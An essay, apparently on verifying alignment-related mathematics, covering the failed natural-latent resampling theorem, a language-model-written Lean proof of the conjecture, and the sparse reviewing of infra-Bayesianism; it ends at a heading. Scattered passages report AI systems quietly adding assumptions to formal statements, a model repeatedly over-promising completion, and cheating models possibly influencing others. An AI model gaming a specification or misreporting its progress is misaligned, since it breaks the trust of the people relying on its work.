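In the first step, Wentworth and Lorell replace L with a variable that equals L with probability p and is otherwise blank. This multiplies every error in the theorem by exactly p. Any counterexample would therefore yield others with arbitrarily small errors, so proving the theorem for tiny errors is enough.

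The second step replaces KL divergence with straight-line distance. If Q is close to P, then D(P‖Q) is approximately 2Σ(√P − √Q)², using natural logarithms. This is twice the squared distance between the points with coordinates √P and √Q.

The third step connects the resampled latent to its target by a path with three legs. Each leg has an average length of at most √(ε/2), so the whole path averages at most 3√(ε/2). Squaring this bound and doubling the result gives 9ε.

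The shrinking in the first step is correct, but the approximation in the second holds only when the ratio Q/P is close to 1 for every outcome that matters. Shrinking P and Q reduces the difference between them but leaves their ratio unchanged. The post argued that √P and √Q become arbitrarily close as the divergence goes to zero, and that KL divergence is smooth. This does not justify the approximation, because the logarithm curves more and more sharply near zero.

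The problem appears with just two outcomes. Let P give them probabilities z and 1 − z, and let Q give them 0.01z and 1 − 0.01z. For small z, the true divergence is z(ln 100 − 0.99), or about 3.615z, while the approximation gives 2(√z − 0.1√z)², or 1.62z. Both go to zero as z shrinks, but the approximation remains too small by a factor of about 2.2. Replacing the hundredth with a millionth makes the true divergence about 12.8z and the approximation about 2z, and the ratio between them grows without limit as that fraction shrinks further.

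When Wentworth and Lorell first saw the objection, they hoped it might not be fatal, because the terms the approximation omits also vanish in the limit. In the first example above, the next term is 0.486z, which goes to zero. But the main term vanishes at the same rate, so the omitted terms never become negligible by comparison. Later that day they agreed the step was invalid.

Besides having a faulty proof, the theorem was false. The two readers, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, had a distribution for which resampling multiplied the larger of the two redundancy errors by more than 10, although the theorem set a maximum of 9. With Lorell's help, they found others for which this factor grows without limit.

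Their distributions are complicated, but a simple one fails in the same way. Two alarms are almost always silent. With probability m both sound, with probability m only the second sounds, and the first never sounds alone. X records whether the first alarm sounded, Y records whether the second did, and L is a copy of X. Mediation is perfect, and I(L;Y|X) is zero. The only error is I(L;X|Y). When the second alarm sounds, which has probability 2m, the first is equally likely to have sounded or not. That uncertainty is 1 bit, so the error averages 2m bits.

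L′ is a sample from P(L|Y). If the second alarm was silent, L′ indicates that the first was silent too. Otherwise, L′ is a coin toss between silence and an alarm. With probability m/2, L′ indicates an alarm although the first alarm was silent. Someone who knows that the first was silent would have been almost certain that the second was silent too, so seeing this value of L′ gives them about log₂(1/m) bits of information about the second alarm. The full calculation gives I(L′;Y|X) as roughly (m/2)(log₂(1/m) + 0.44) bits. For m equal to one in a trillion, that is about 10.1 times the original error, and the ratio keeps rising as m falls.

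Such false reports never occurred under the original L, so they added nothing to the original errors. The theorem also assumed that every combination of values has a nonzero probability. The example can meet this assumption if the missing combinations are given a probability far below m, which hardly changes the figures. This example does not refute the conjecture, because L is a copy of X and is already a deterministic natural latent with error 2m.

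### How the readers found it

Soon after the resampling theorem appeared, Gillen had commented that the shrinking step felt like magic and made him suspicious, but that everything else made sense. His suspicion was reasonable but a little misplaced, since the shrinking is valid and the proof goes wrong when the next step relies on it.

He and Harwood then worked through the whole proof in a project with the research group Dovetail. As they explain in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), they wanted practice with proofs of this kind and had planned to try for the bounty, but Wentworth and Lorell closed it just before the project began. They decided instead to understand each step and try to improve the constant. After about 20 hours they found the flaw, then spent several more days understanding and verifying it. They reported it in a comment under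 the theorem in mid-October 2025.

Reading the proof had not been enough to find the error. Gillen later said that they had gone through it carefully and felt confident of every step before the strange numbers appeared. They were running numerical experiments only to look for evidence that a smaller constant was possible. When a ratio came out above the proven limit, Gillen was convinced it was a rounding error and spent a full day looking for it in his code.

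Wentworth and Lorell's own searches had earlier produced similar violations, with nearly all the probability on one outcome, and they too had put these down to numerical error. The plot in their post suggested a worst case of about 8ε, just inside the bound of 9ε, and they took this as a sign that there was room for improvement.

Rounding error was a sensible guess. In the alarm example the ratio passes 9 only when m is below about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, and one of the later counterexamples used probabilities of 10⁻⁹⁰. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so it stores 1 − 10⁻⁹⁰ as exactly 1. To rule out rounding, Harwood and Gillen switched to sympy, a mathematics package that can calculate to any number of digits. Sympy had a bug that occasionally dropped precision without warning, so they switched again to Mathematica. By then they also had the algebraic explanation, which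 does not depend on any program.

A few updates later, Wentworth and Lorell estimated a more than 80% chance that this was a fatal flaw for a large part of their theory. They added corrections to the affected posts and thanked the two readers for finding the error.

This is the most informative kind of check a forum proof can get, and it happened largely by luck. Two people who knew enough mathematics wanted practice on this proof and were curious about the constant. Neither the congratulations nor Gillen's first reading had indicated a problem.

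### What happened to the September paper

Wentworth and Lorell published *Natural Latents* between the proof and its refutation. They had written a version with stochastic latents about a year earlier but had come to think it mediocre, because every result needed an awkward caveat. The new version uses only deterministic latents. When they introduced it on the forum, they said the recent proof let them do this without losing generality, a remark they later had to correct.

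The theorems in the paper do not use the conjecture. Wentworth and Lorell assume the deterministic conditions from the start and prove what follows from them. Their central theorem concerns two latents for the same observations: M, which mediates between X and Y, and R, which either observation nearly determines. It states that M nearly determines R. A short independent proof confirms this. By the standard rules for mutual information,

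I(R;X|M) ≤ I(X;Y|M) + H(R|Y).

What M and X together leave uncertain about R is at most H(R|X). Adding this to both sides gives

H(R|M) ≤ I(X;Y|M) + H(R|X) + H(R|Y).

This matches the paper's bound of the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Anyone can check the argument in a few minutes, and it doesn't involve resampling or approximating KL divergence.

The paper's theorems do now appear to apply less widely. If the conjecture holds with a small constant, anyone who finds a stochastic natural latent in data knows that a good deterministic one exists and can apply the theorems to it. Without the conjecture, they have to find the deterministic latent themselves, and there may not be one. A reader who checked every proof in the paper would have found no error, because the mistaken claim was in the introduction on the forum.

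The paper also assumes that the two agents make exactly the same predictions about X and Y. Wentworth already knew this assumption was hard to relax, because he had published a counterexample to the obvious relaxation in June 2024. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* considers a channel that carries a million random bits. One agent is almost sure that the output is an exact copy of the input, and the other is almost sure that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's theory a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰.

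The KL divergence between the two agents' predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction, as much evidence as 50 heads in a row give that a coin is double-headed. The entire million-bit message is a natural latent for the first agent, while a constant is one for the second, because there is nothing to explain. Each latent has an error of about a billionth of a bit (2⁻³⁰) under the corresponding agent's predictions, but the first contains a million bits more information than the second. Longer messages widen this gap without limit, so no bound proportional to the divergence between the agents can hold.

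Wentworth himself raised this as a potential weakness in his earlier results. What went wrong fourteen months later was similar, because in both cases an outcome so unlikely that it barely affects one KL divergence has an enormous effect on another quantity. The authors therefore knew that tiny probabilities could make an intuitive claim about KL divergence false, but they did not recognize another such case when their numerical searches produced one.

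### Attempts at repair

Wentworth and Lorell recorded their attempts to save the theorem in comments beneath it. They hoped to show that the natural latent conditions can be imposed on a distribution one after another, and that the errors simply add. Lorell soon refuted the most general form of this claim numerically, but they proved the claim for the two redundancy conditions after some discussion with a language model.

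Starting from the true distribution P, the lemma first makes L depend on X alone, by using P(L|X), and then averages the result so that it depends on Y alone. If R is the final distribution, the lemma says that

D(P‖R) ≤ I(L;X|Y) + I(L;Y|X).

The proof is short. Let S be the distribution in which L comes directly from P(L|Y). Then D(P‖R) equals D(P‖S) + D(S‖R). The first term is I(L;X|Y), and the second is at most I(L;Y|X), because averaging two distributions in the same way cannot increase the KL divergence between them.

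This lemma still holds, but it cannot replace the false theorem. It measures how far R is from the original distribution, so it weights each outcome by its original probability. The failed proof needed the distance from the resampled distribution, which gives weight to outcomes that were very rare under the original one, such as the false reports in the alarm example.

On 31 October Lorell published a proof that resampling works if error is measured instead by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. The average is never less than half of either one, so no outcome can contribute more than 1 bit times its probability, and rare, surprising outcomes have much less effect on the error. The square root of this divergence is also a true distance, so the three-leg argument needs no approximation. Each error after resampling is at most five times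 the sum of the original three errors.

The proof is correct, but Lorell was not sure that the theory should adopt the new measure, because KL divergence has a clearer meaning and the theory's other theorems use it. One commenter, who remembered the earlier counterexample, asked a language model to write a program to search for another. The program found none, but the commenter admitted they had not read the code. The search is weak evidence by itself, though it took far less effort than the 20 hours Harwood and Gillen spent on the first theorem.

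Harwood and Gillen returned to the original conjecture and worked on it part-time until January 2026. They began with two deterministic latents that are always available. A constant has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is I(X;Y). A copy of X mediates perfectly but has a redundancy error of H(X|Y). On the noisy line from the first section, the constant has an error of 0.531 bits and the copy 0.469 bits. The constant is better when X and Y are nearly independent, and the copy when they are nearly identical.

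Harwood and Gillen then searched by computer for the best latents of each kind when X, Y and L each take only two values. When X and Y were each 50–50, the best deterministic latent was always about as good as the better of the constant and the copy. The best stochastic latent sometimes did better, but the sum of the three errors for the deterministic latent was never more than about 1.82 times the sum for the stochastic one. They found no larger ratio with other probabilities for X and Y, or in tens of hours of automated searches that included variables with three values, where the largest reliable ratios were around 1.79.

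This was better evidence than the plot in the resampling post, because they now knew that extreme probabilities could hide counterexamples and had spent months trying to find one. But it covered only very small cases. With more values, the search kept getting stuck on latents that were only locally optimal, and a few apparent records disappeared when they checked more closely.

For two values and 50–50 probabilities, they nearly had a proof. They found a formula for the best stochastic latent, which involves a root of a sixth-degree polynomial, and showed that every small change to that latent increases the error. They had not ruled out that a quite different latent could do better, although they expected ruling this out to be fairly easy.

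The general case was still open. One plan was to prove that no stochastic latent can have an error much smaller than the smallest of I(X;Y), H(X|Y) and H(Y|X). The conjecture would follow, since the constant latent or a copy of X or Y always achieves that error. A commenter showed that this cannot work in general. Let X and Y be strings of 2k random bits that agree on the first k and are otherwise independent. The shared half is a natural latent with zero error, but all three quantities are k bits. Harwood and Gillen thanked the commenter for pointing this out. They had also tried bounding the error of a random mixture of deterministic latents, but the standard inequality for such mixtures gives a bound in the wrong direction, and the reversed versions they found had a constant that could grow without limit.

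They still thought the conjecture was true but had no good leads on a general proof. They suggested that an automated theorem prover might produce one within a year or two. In August 2026, Lorell published a proof that language models had written in Lean.

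## The same conjecture proved in Lean with language models

Lorell published the new proof on 11 August 2026, seven months after Harwood and Gillen's guess and almost a year after he and Wentworth announced the failed proof. He had spent about a month trying different ways of getting language models to find a proof and write it in Lean.

Lorell published no prose version and joked that the argument was unfit for human company. When a reader asked why a problem that looked so simple had been so hard, he had no idea. He hadn't gone over the proof's details very carefully, which he called both a drawback and an advantage of working in Lean. By contrast, the authors could explain every step of the 2025 proof, but one of those steps was false.

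Another forum member had tried the same thing with Fable, one of Anthropic's models. After about two weeks, Fable produced what it presented as a proof of a similar result with a large constant. The forum member did not trust it and asked for a Lean version, but gave up after a week because Fable repeatedly estimated that it would finish in a couple more sessions and never did. By then it had found and repaired flaws in its own argument dozens of times, and the forum member could not tell how much of the argument was valid. Lorell would have had the same difficulty with a prose proof from a language model. Because his proof was in Lean, readers could accept the argument as correct and concentrate on the statement.

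### The theorem and its constant

The 2025 conjecture was about the largest of a latent's three errors, while the new theorem is about their sum. For any latent L, the total stochastic error is

S(L) = I(X;Y|L) + I(L;X|Y) + I(L;Y|X).

For a latent G that is a function of X and Y, the total deterministic error is

D(G) = I(X;Y|G) + H(G|X) + H(G|Y).

The theorem holds for any X and Y with finitely many possible values. For every joint distribution of X and Y, there is a function G such that D(G) ≤ C · S(L) for every latent L. The constant C is the same for all distributions, and the proof gives C = 1771.

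Lorell considers this form stronger than his original target. It requires a single G, with no randomness of its own, to do well against every L. Using the same G for every L adds no difficulty, since a finite table allows only finitely many different functions, and the one with the smallest D(G) is best whatever L is. Switching from the largest error to the sum also makes little difference to whether a constant exists, because the sum of three errors is always between one and three times the largest. But it does affect the comparison with the withdrawn 2025 theorem. If no stochastic error exceeds ε, then S(L) is at most 3ε, and the new theorem guarantees a deterministic latent whose errors are all at most 5,313ε, compared with 9ε in the withdrawn theorem.

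A guarantee this loose is rarely useful. A constant latent has an error of I(X;Y), and a copy of Y has an error of H(Y|X). These add up to H(Y), so the smaller is at most half of H(Y). If X and Y are single bits, one of these trivial latents therefore has a total error of half a bit or less, and the theorem guarantees a smaller error only when S(L) is below 0.00028 bits.

In the earlier example of two batches of 500 coin flips, even a much smaller C would not help. The coin's bias mediates perfectly between the batches, but each redundancy error is about half a bit, because a second batch halves the variance of the estimated bias. S(L) is therefore about 1 bit. A constant latent has a total error of about 3.4 bits, so C would have to be below 3.4 for the theorem to guarantee anything better.

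In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, Wentworth and Lorell planned to use the result in practice by taking the sets of three variables that reveal a stochastic latent in data and computing the deterministic constraint that links them. Suppose an analyst finds three such yes-or-no variables, with an error of 0.01 bits on each condition. With C = 1771, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 53 bits, which is useless for variables that hold 1 bit each. A constant of 2 would lower the bound to 0.06 bits.

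The resampling step had failed because its error could grow without limit as some probabilities shrank. Until August 2026, nobody could rule out that the conjecture failed in the same way. The Lean proof rules this out for every finite distribution. It also means that Wentworth and Lorell were right in principle when they said of their September paper that using only deterministic latents loses no generality.

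Lorell would also like a constructive proof, which would show how to build G. Without one, an analyst who knows that a good G exists still has to find it. For tiny tables, the analyst can try every way of sorting the cells into groups. Two bits give a table of four cells, which can be grouped in 15 ways. A three-by-three table has 21,147 groupings, and a four-by-four table has over 10 billion.

Wentworth and Lorell had expected the result to be foundational. A forum member who put a great deal of computing into the follow-up called it a fun challenge, but did not think it particularly important for the study of natural abstractions compared with many other things.

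### From 1771 down to 96

That forum member, working with Fable, reduced the constant to 698. A later contribution to Lorell's code reduced it to 96, and the contributor was optimistic about reaching single digits soon. Another reader set up a prediction market on how low it would be by the end of September.

Lorell's first priority was a constant between about 2 and 5. When someone asked whether improving it from 1771 to 500 would matter, the answer was that the size mattered mainly for what people could learn from the proof. If the true constant is about 2, a proof with a constant of 500 probably relies on mechanisms that have little to do with why the conjecture is true. One reader promised to spend as long as it took to understand the proof once someone had a small constant. Until then, there may not be much point in reading the argument closely.

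Examples give lower bounds on the constant C. The ratio of 1.82 that Harwood and Gillen found comes from an example that takes only a few lines to compute. Let X be a fair bit and Y a copy of it with 11% noise. I(X;Y) and H(Y|X) are then both almost exactly half a bit, so the constant latent and the copy each have a total error of about half a bit, and no other function of X and Y does better. A noisy latent has a smaller error. When X and Y agree, it equals their common value, flipped 5% of the time, and when they disagree, it is a coin toss. Its mediation error is about 0.070 bits and each redundancy error is a little over 0.102 bits, for a total of 0.275. Half a bit divided by 0.275 is 1.82, so C must be at least that large.

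Harwood and Gillen's searches had found no larger ratio. Lorell kept seeing about 1.838 in his own tests and thought the true constant was probably close to that. A forum member doubted this and then published a lower bound of 1.948. The numerical searches had again missed the worst cases, though this time it mattered little. The upper bound is 96, so the true constant could still be anywhere between 1.948 and 96, including where Lorell hoped it would be.

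### How readers checked the statement

Lean verified that the code proves the formal statement, but readers still had to decide whether that statement correctly expressed the conjecture. One reader warned that a language model can easily prove something other than what its user intended, even when the proof is short and easy to follow.

This conjecture is easier to check than much recent formal mathematics. Xena describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that relies on over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. The statement about natural latents needs only finite probability distributions and some sums of logarithms. One reader examined Lorell's top-level statement and the custom definitions behind it, and thought they were correct.

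Even a simple definition, such as that of KL divergence, can go wrong in Lean, where dividing by zero and taking the logarithm of zero both give zero. A careless definition would add nothing for an outcome that P allows and Q rules out, although the true divergence is infinite. This problem doesn't affect the errors of a natural latent, because each one compares the true distribution with a product of that distribution's own conditional probabilities, which is never zero for an outcome that can occur.

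An extra assumption would do more harm. If the formal statement covered only latents that are functions of X, H(L|X) would be zero and H(L|Y) would equal I(L;X|Y). L would then already be a deterministic latent with the same total error, so the conjecture would hold with C = 1 and be almost useless. This is a realistic worry, since one forum member who had worked on formalizing the conjecture had seen AI systems add assumptions to make the task easier.

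Another reader asked two language models to look for exploits in the code and to compare the statement with the intended theorem. The models found nothing wrong. The reader joked that the result was probably real unless all the AIs were in a conspiracy. Someone replied that this could happen without a conspiracy, because reading text written by a cheating model might lead another model to cheat too. That is speculative, but two models could certainly misread a definition in the same way. Their agreement is some evidence for the result, though less than the agreement of two people who worked separately.

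The forum member who had seen models add assumptions provided that kind of evidence. They had written their own formal statement of the conjecture before Lorell's post appeared, without using AI. The proof of this second statement consists of Lorell's files and a small amount of extra code to bridge the two versions. Lean checks the bridging code too. If Lorell's statement had contained a hidden assumption that made the problem easy, the second statement probably could not have been derived from his theorem so briefly.

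They then ran the result through Lean's *Comparator*, which checks a submitted proof against a statement in a separate, trusted file. According to its instructions, the tool also confirms that every definition the statement depends on is the same in both files, so a solution that quietly redefines entropy would fail.

The forum member concluded that they no longer had to trust any AI output, which seems right. Other people have to read the handwritten statement or trust its author, but they can ignore the proof and Lorell's definitions.

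Comparator's guarantee holds only if the user has not compiled the solution beforehand, because hostile code could have altered the trusted file. The guarantee also does not cover definitions that this file leaves for the solver to supply. One example from Lean is a challenge to determine whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, which leaves a proposition blank and requires a proof that the hypothesis is equivalent to it. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a solver can fill the blank with the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence trivially. A person or an additional checker therefore has to look at what went into the blank.

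All of this relies on the kernel. Lean's developers had fixed the July bug two weeks before Lorell's post. Someone would have had to exploit it on purpose, and Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to. Breitner works on Lean and wrote con-leche, a formally verified proof checker that mathematicians used in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Lorell's code is public, so anyone who still suspects the kernel can check it with con-leche or one of the many other checkers now available.

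### Two mismatches

The first mismatch was in the improvement to 698. A forum member had Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, audit the new code. The model rebuilt everything from a clean copy, found no unproved steps, and confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Such an audit is not enough for code from an untrusted source. The Lean Language Reference warns that a program can add theorems that the kernel never checked, or change how Lean interprets a statement, and that the list of axioms may not reveal either.

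The audit found a discrepancy that the compiler would not flag, because every theorem in the code was correct. The announced constant, 698, appeared in a theorem called T_le_698, which bounds a quantity named T. The repository's two main theorems, which other people would import and use, still had the constant 1771.

The second mismatch concerned the meaning of redundancy and arose in the extension to more than two variables. With two observed variables, redundancy means that either one is enough to estimate the latent. With more, it can be defined in several ways. Strong redundancy requires that any single variable be enough, while weak redundancy requires only that the remaining variables together be enough when any one is left out. These conditions are identical for two variables.

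A latent can satisfy weak redundancy perfectly without satisfying strong redundancy. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent coin tosses, and let X₃ record whether they differ. Any two of these bits determine the third, so a latent consisting of all three satisfies the weak condition perfectly. It also mediates perfectly, since knowing it determines every bit. But strong redundancy fails, because someone who sees only one bit is still missing a full bit of information about the latent. In Wentworth and Lorell's gas example, the temperature is interesting largely because it is strongly redundant, meaning that one chunk of the gas is enough to estimate it.

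The forum member who had reached 698 obtained a Lean proof for any number of variables, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. They read the formal statements and definitions and were happy with them, but later noticed, to their embarrassment, that the proof gave a bound for weak natural latents instead of the strong ones they had intended. For a gas of a thousand chunks, the theorem would have guaranteed a deterministic latent, but recovering it might have required 999 of the chunks.

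They soon updated the code, which now has bounds for weak latents, strong latents and every condition in between. The constants depend on the number of variables, so the guarantee may be of little use for systems with very many parts.

No automatic check would have caught this, because the weak theorem is true and the proof is valid. The author had read the definitions and still missed it at first. Xena describes a similar mismatch in one of the papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. The paper has a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Xena considers an impressive achievement in itself. In both cases, only someone who knew which theorem to expect could notice that the code contained a different one.

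### A stricter version that fails

The same forum member disliked bounding the sum of the errors, because such a bound lets the deterministic latent have a worse mediation error than the stochastic one if its redundancy errors are small enough to compensate. They wanted a theorem in which G mediates at least as well as L and has redundancy errors at most a constant times those of L.

This version is false. Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample, which its user posted, saying the subject was above their head. The counterexample uses the noisy line from the first section, where X is a fair bit and Y is a copy of X with 10% noise, so I(X;Y) is 0.531 bits and H(X|Y) is 0.469 bits. L equals X a random 1% of the time and is otherwise blank.

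X and Y have their usual 0.531 bits of mutual information when L is blank and none when L shows X, so L's mediation error is 99% of 0.531, or 0.5257 bits. Someone who knows Y learns something new about L from X only when L isn't blank, so one redundancy error is 1% of 0.469, or about 0.0047 bits. The other is zero, because Y adds nothing about L once X is known.

Now G has to mediate at least as well, with an error of at most 0.5257 bits. The constant latent's mediation error is slightly too high, at 0.5310 bits, so G must give different labels to at least two of the four combinations of X and Y. We can arrange these combinations in a ring, 00, 01, 11, 10, so that neighbours share the value of either X or Y. If G separates 00 from 01, for example, then knowing that X is 0 leaves a 90–10 uncertainty about G, which is 0.469 bits. X is 0 half the time, so this separation adds 0.2345 bits to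 the redundancy errors. Separating any of the other three pairs of neighbours adds the same amount. A label that changes somewhere on the way round the ring has to change back before the start, so G separates at least two pairs, and its redundancy errors total at least 0.469 bits.

This is 100 times the redundancy error of L. If L shows X only 0.1% of the time, the ratio is 1,000, and it has no upper limit. The stricter version therefore fails for every constant.

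The counterexample depends on the constant latent narrowly missing the limit. If G is allowed a mediation error up to 0.01 bits larger than L's, the constant latent is acceptable whenever L shows X less than about 1.9% of the time, and the ratio in this family of examples can't exceed about 53. If G is allowed a mediation error up to 10% larger, the ratio stays below 11. Lorell's theorem avoids the problem in the same way. L's total error is about 0.530 bits and the constant latent's is 0.531, so they are almost equally good by that measure.

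L has an advantage here because it can be random. It can copy X some fraction of the time, say 1%, and be constant otherwise, and varying that fraction gives any mediation error between those of a copy and a constant. A deterministic latent must be a fixed function of X and Y, and with only four combinations to label, there are very few such functions. When the rule requires an exact level of mediation, G may therefore need much more redundancy error than L to meet it.

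Claude suggested another way to strengthen the theorem, which is to multiply the mediation error by a weight w before adding up the errors. Lorell's theorem covers w = 1. For any other weight, it implies a version whose constant is the larger of C times w and C divided by w. It doesn't settle whether one constant works for all weights.

A language model also produced the counterexample, but people can check it without Lean. The forum member agreed that the stricter version was false and turned to a weaker one. They thought it might be true and still preferred it to the sum.

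## Infra-Bayesianism: a long theory with few readers

The conjecture about natural latents fits in a few lines, and anyone who has taken a first course in information theory can work out what it means. Readers of infra-Bayesianism have to learn much more before they reach the first theorem. Appel published five posts of proofs alongside the original 2020 sequence. LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, *Infra-Bayesianism*, lists estimated reading times for the five that total 153 minutes, but those estimates assume ordinary prose, and mathematics takes far longer to read. None of the five had any comments by May 2026.

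### Beliefs as sets of distributions

Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. A Bayesian agent spreads its belief over that range and ends up with a single probability, say 0.5, so it will pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that is worth $1 if the coin lands heads. An infra-Bayesian agent's belief is the set of all distributions with a chance of heads from 0.3 to 0.7. It values a bet at the lowest expected payoff in that set, so it values the same ticket at 30 cents.

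A ticket on tails is also worth 30 cents, because the chance of tails may be as low as 0.3. But the two tickets together are worth $1, since one of them must win. These values don't add up the way ordinary expectations do, so a checker has to be careful wherever a proof splits an average into parts.

In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explained that such sets come from imprecise probability theory, which had been used mostly by decision theorists and economists. She and Appel brought them into the theory of learning agents.

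Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives an example in which the pessimism prevents a loss. Two yes-or-no questions are each equally likely to have either answer. Omega, who knows the answers and can predict how people will bet, chooses which question to ask. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian, sees an even chance of being right and accepts. But Omega asks him a question he will get wrong unless he would get both right, which happens only a quarter of the time, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents a round. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, allows for every way Omega's choice might depend on the answers. In the worst case she loses money however she bets, so she refuses.

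### Why the agent can't update each distribution separately

A Bayesian agent revises its distribution by Bayes' rule when it learns something new. The obvious extension, revising every distribution in the set this way, can make an agent abandon a good plan.

Suppose somebody tosses the unknown coin and a fair coin, hides both, and announces only whether they match. The agent may then pay 45 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the fair coin landed heads. Before the announcement, the best plan is to buy the ticket whatever is announced. The fair coin has an even chance of heads, so this plan gains 5 cents on average under every distribution in the set.

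Now the agent hears that the coins match. If the unknown coin has a chance p of heads, then by Bayes' rule the fair coin also has a chance p of having landed heads. The set now ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, so the ticket is worth only 30 cents and the agent refuses to pay 45. If the coins don't match, the chance is 1 − p, which covers the same range, so the agent refuses again. In both cases, the agent gives up a profit it could count on before the announcement.

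Kosoy and Appel's remedy keeps two more numbers with each distribution. The first is a weight, equal to the probability that the distribution gave to the observation, and the second is the expected payoff from the cases that did not happen. In this example, a match has a probability of one half for every p. If the agent had planned to buy after a mismatch, that branch contributes ½(1 − p − 0.45). Buying now adds ½(p − 0.45), for a total of 5 cents whatever p is. Refusing now leaves a total of ½(0.55 − p), a loss of 7.5 cents when p is 0.7, so the agent buys, as planned. In their own example, updating each distribution separately makes two answers look equally good, although one guarantees an expected reward of 0.5 and the other only 0.25.

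An infradistribution is, in general, a set of pairs (m, b), where m is a weighted distribution and b is the payoff from elsewhere. The value of a payoff function f is the smallest m(f) + b in the set, where m(f) is the total of f weighted by m. The set must be non-empty, closed and convex, and meet several further conditions. Some intermediate steps also let m take negative values if b is large enough to make up for them. A main theorem shows that infradistributions correspond exactly to a certain class of rules that assign values to payoff functions, so a proof can switch between the two descriptions. Because the set of possible histories is usually infinite, the proofs need functional analysis. Someone who wrote a long summary in 2021 reported going back and forth between twenty Wikipedia pages and still having trouble.

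Kosoy later pointed out that the economic theorists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had published an equivalent update rule in 1993. Their work is good evidence for the rule because they had no connection to the forum posts. But Kosoy considers the main novelty to be the combination of imprecise probability with learning theory, and the 1993 paper is not evidence for or against that combination.

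### What a regret theorem guarantees

In infra-Bayesianism, a learning agent has many hypotheses, and each one is a law that limits what can happen after each action without fully determining it. An imagined opponent called Murphy, who knows the agent's policy, chooses whatever within those limits hurts the agent most over its whole lifetime.

The regret of a policy under a law is its worst-case loss minus the smallest worst-case loss that any policy can achieve under that law. The loss is an average over the agent's life, with later rounds discounted by a factor γ. As γ approaches 1, the agent has more time to explore. A class of laws is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret under every law in the class goes to zero as γ approaches 1.

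David Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) presents a theorem of Kosoy's about such classes. It has these assumptions:

- There are finitely many actions and observations, and the loss in each round is bounded.
- Each law has finitely many hidden states. The distribution of the next state must lie in a closed convex set that depends on the current state and the action.
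- From any state the agent can reach any other with probability one, whatever Murphy does within the law.

The theorem is that a class of such laws is learnable. The third assumption excludes traps. For example, pressing the left button might lead to permanent bliss under one law and permanent misery under another, while the right button does the reverse. No policy has low regret under both laws, and neither the classical theory nor infra-Bayesianism has a good account of what to do.

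Matolcsi writes out the proof for the simplest case, where there are no hidden states and each action has the same limits in every round. The agent mostly takes the action with the best average so far and tries the others less and less often. If some action guarantees an expected reward of 30 cents, its observed average cannot stay much below 30 cents, however Murphy behaves. The agent therefore won't stick with an action that has averaged less. Anyone who has taken a first course in probability can follow this argument. The general theorem is harder, and Matolcsi states it without proof.

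A reader could easily overestimate the theorem's guarantee, because its strength depends on which laws the agent starts with, and the theorem does not specify them. Suppose the agent can either bet on the unknown coin, winning $1 for heads, or take a sure 35 cents. Under the law that the chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.7, betting guarantees an average of only 30 cents. An agent that always takes the 35 cents therefore has zero regret, even if the coin lands heads 60% of the time. It has to do better only if its class also includes a narrower law that the coin obeys, such as a chance between 0.55 and 0.65. Low regret under that law requires an average of about 55 cents.

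### How many people have read the proofs

Matolcsi reported in early 2023 that, according to Kosoy, only three people fully understood the original sequence. A commenter assumed that two of them were Kosoy and Appel and asked who the third was. Another forum member asked a prominent researcher for an opinion of the theory, saying that very few people seemed able to evaluate Kosoy's claims directly. In LessWrong's review of posts from 2020, one member called the sequence their favourite work of that year on the foundations of agency, but said they did not actually understand it.

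The comment counts fall steeply as the posts become more technical. LessWrong lists 62 comments on the introduction, 20 on the first technical post, 7 on the second, and none on the eleven posts that consist of proofs, by Appel, Kosoy and Gelb. Nobody left a public record of having checked those proofs, though readers may have asked about them under the main posts, on the chat server or in private.

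There was strong demand for explanations of infra-Bayesianism. In March 2022, a post advertising a job helping to communicate the theory received 130 points, more than the introduction itself. A series of beginners' videos received 140 that September, the same month a set of exercises appeared. Other people wrote at least half a dozen summaries, and there were prizes for work on the theory and for explaining it. The writer of an alignment newsletter understood the sequence well enough to summarize it only after hearing Kosoy on AXRP (2021), about six months after the posts came out. The 2021 summary gives a map of the theory, and Kosoy and Appel answered all its writer's questions, but it leaves out many proofs, and the writer was not sure of having understood them all. Outside the forums, the mathematics wiki nLab has an entry on infra-Bayesianism, but it is only a few sentences long and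 nobody had revised it after May 2023.

Explanations help people decide whether to read the proofs, but they don't test them. Apart from Kosoy and Appel, a generous count gives eight named people who have published work that applies, extends or tests the theory:

- Yegreg applied the physicalist branch of the theory to quantum mechanics.
- Hannah Gabor wrote about bargaining between infra-Bayesian agents.
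- Pablo Villalobos compared infradistributions with causal abstractions.
- A forum member called harfe worked on infra-Bayesian logic and refuted one of Kosoy's conjectures.
- Thomas Larsen wrote a summary that includes a decision problem on which the theory fails.
- Marcus Ogren proposed a change to the physicalist branch.
- Matolcsi studied the performance guarantees.
- Gelb rewrote the basic theory with new proof sections.

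Of these eight, Matolcsi and Gelb came closest to checking the basic learning theory, because they wrote out proofs themselves. Kosoy mentored Matolcsi and contributed comments and mathematical examples to Gelb's rewrite, so neither worked independently of her.

### Matolcsi's three months with the theory

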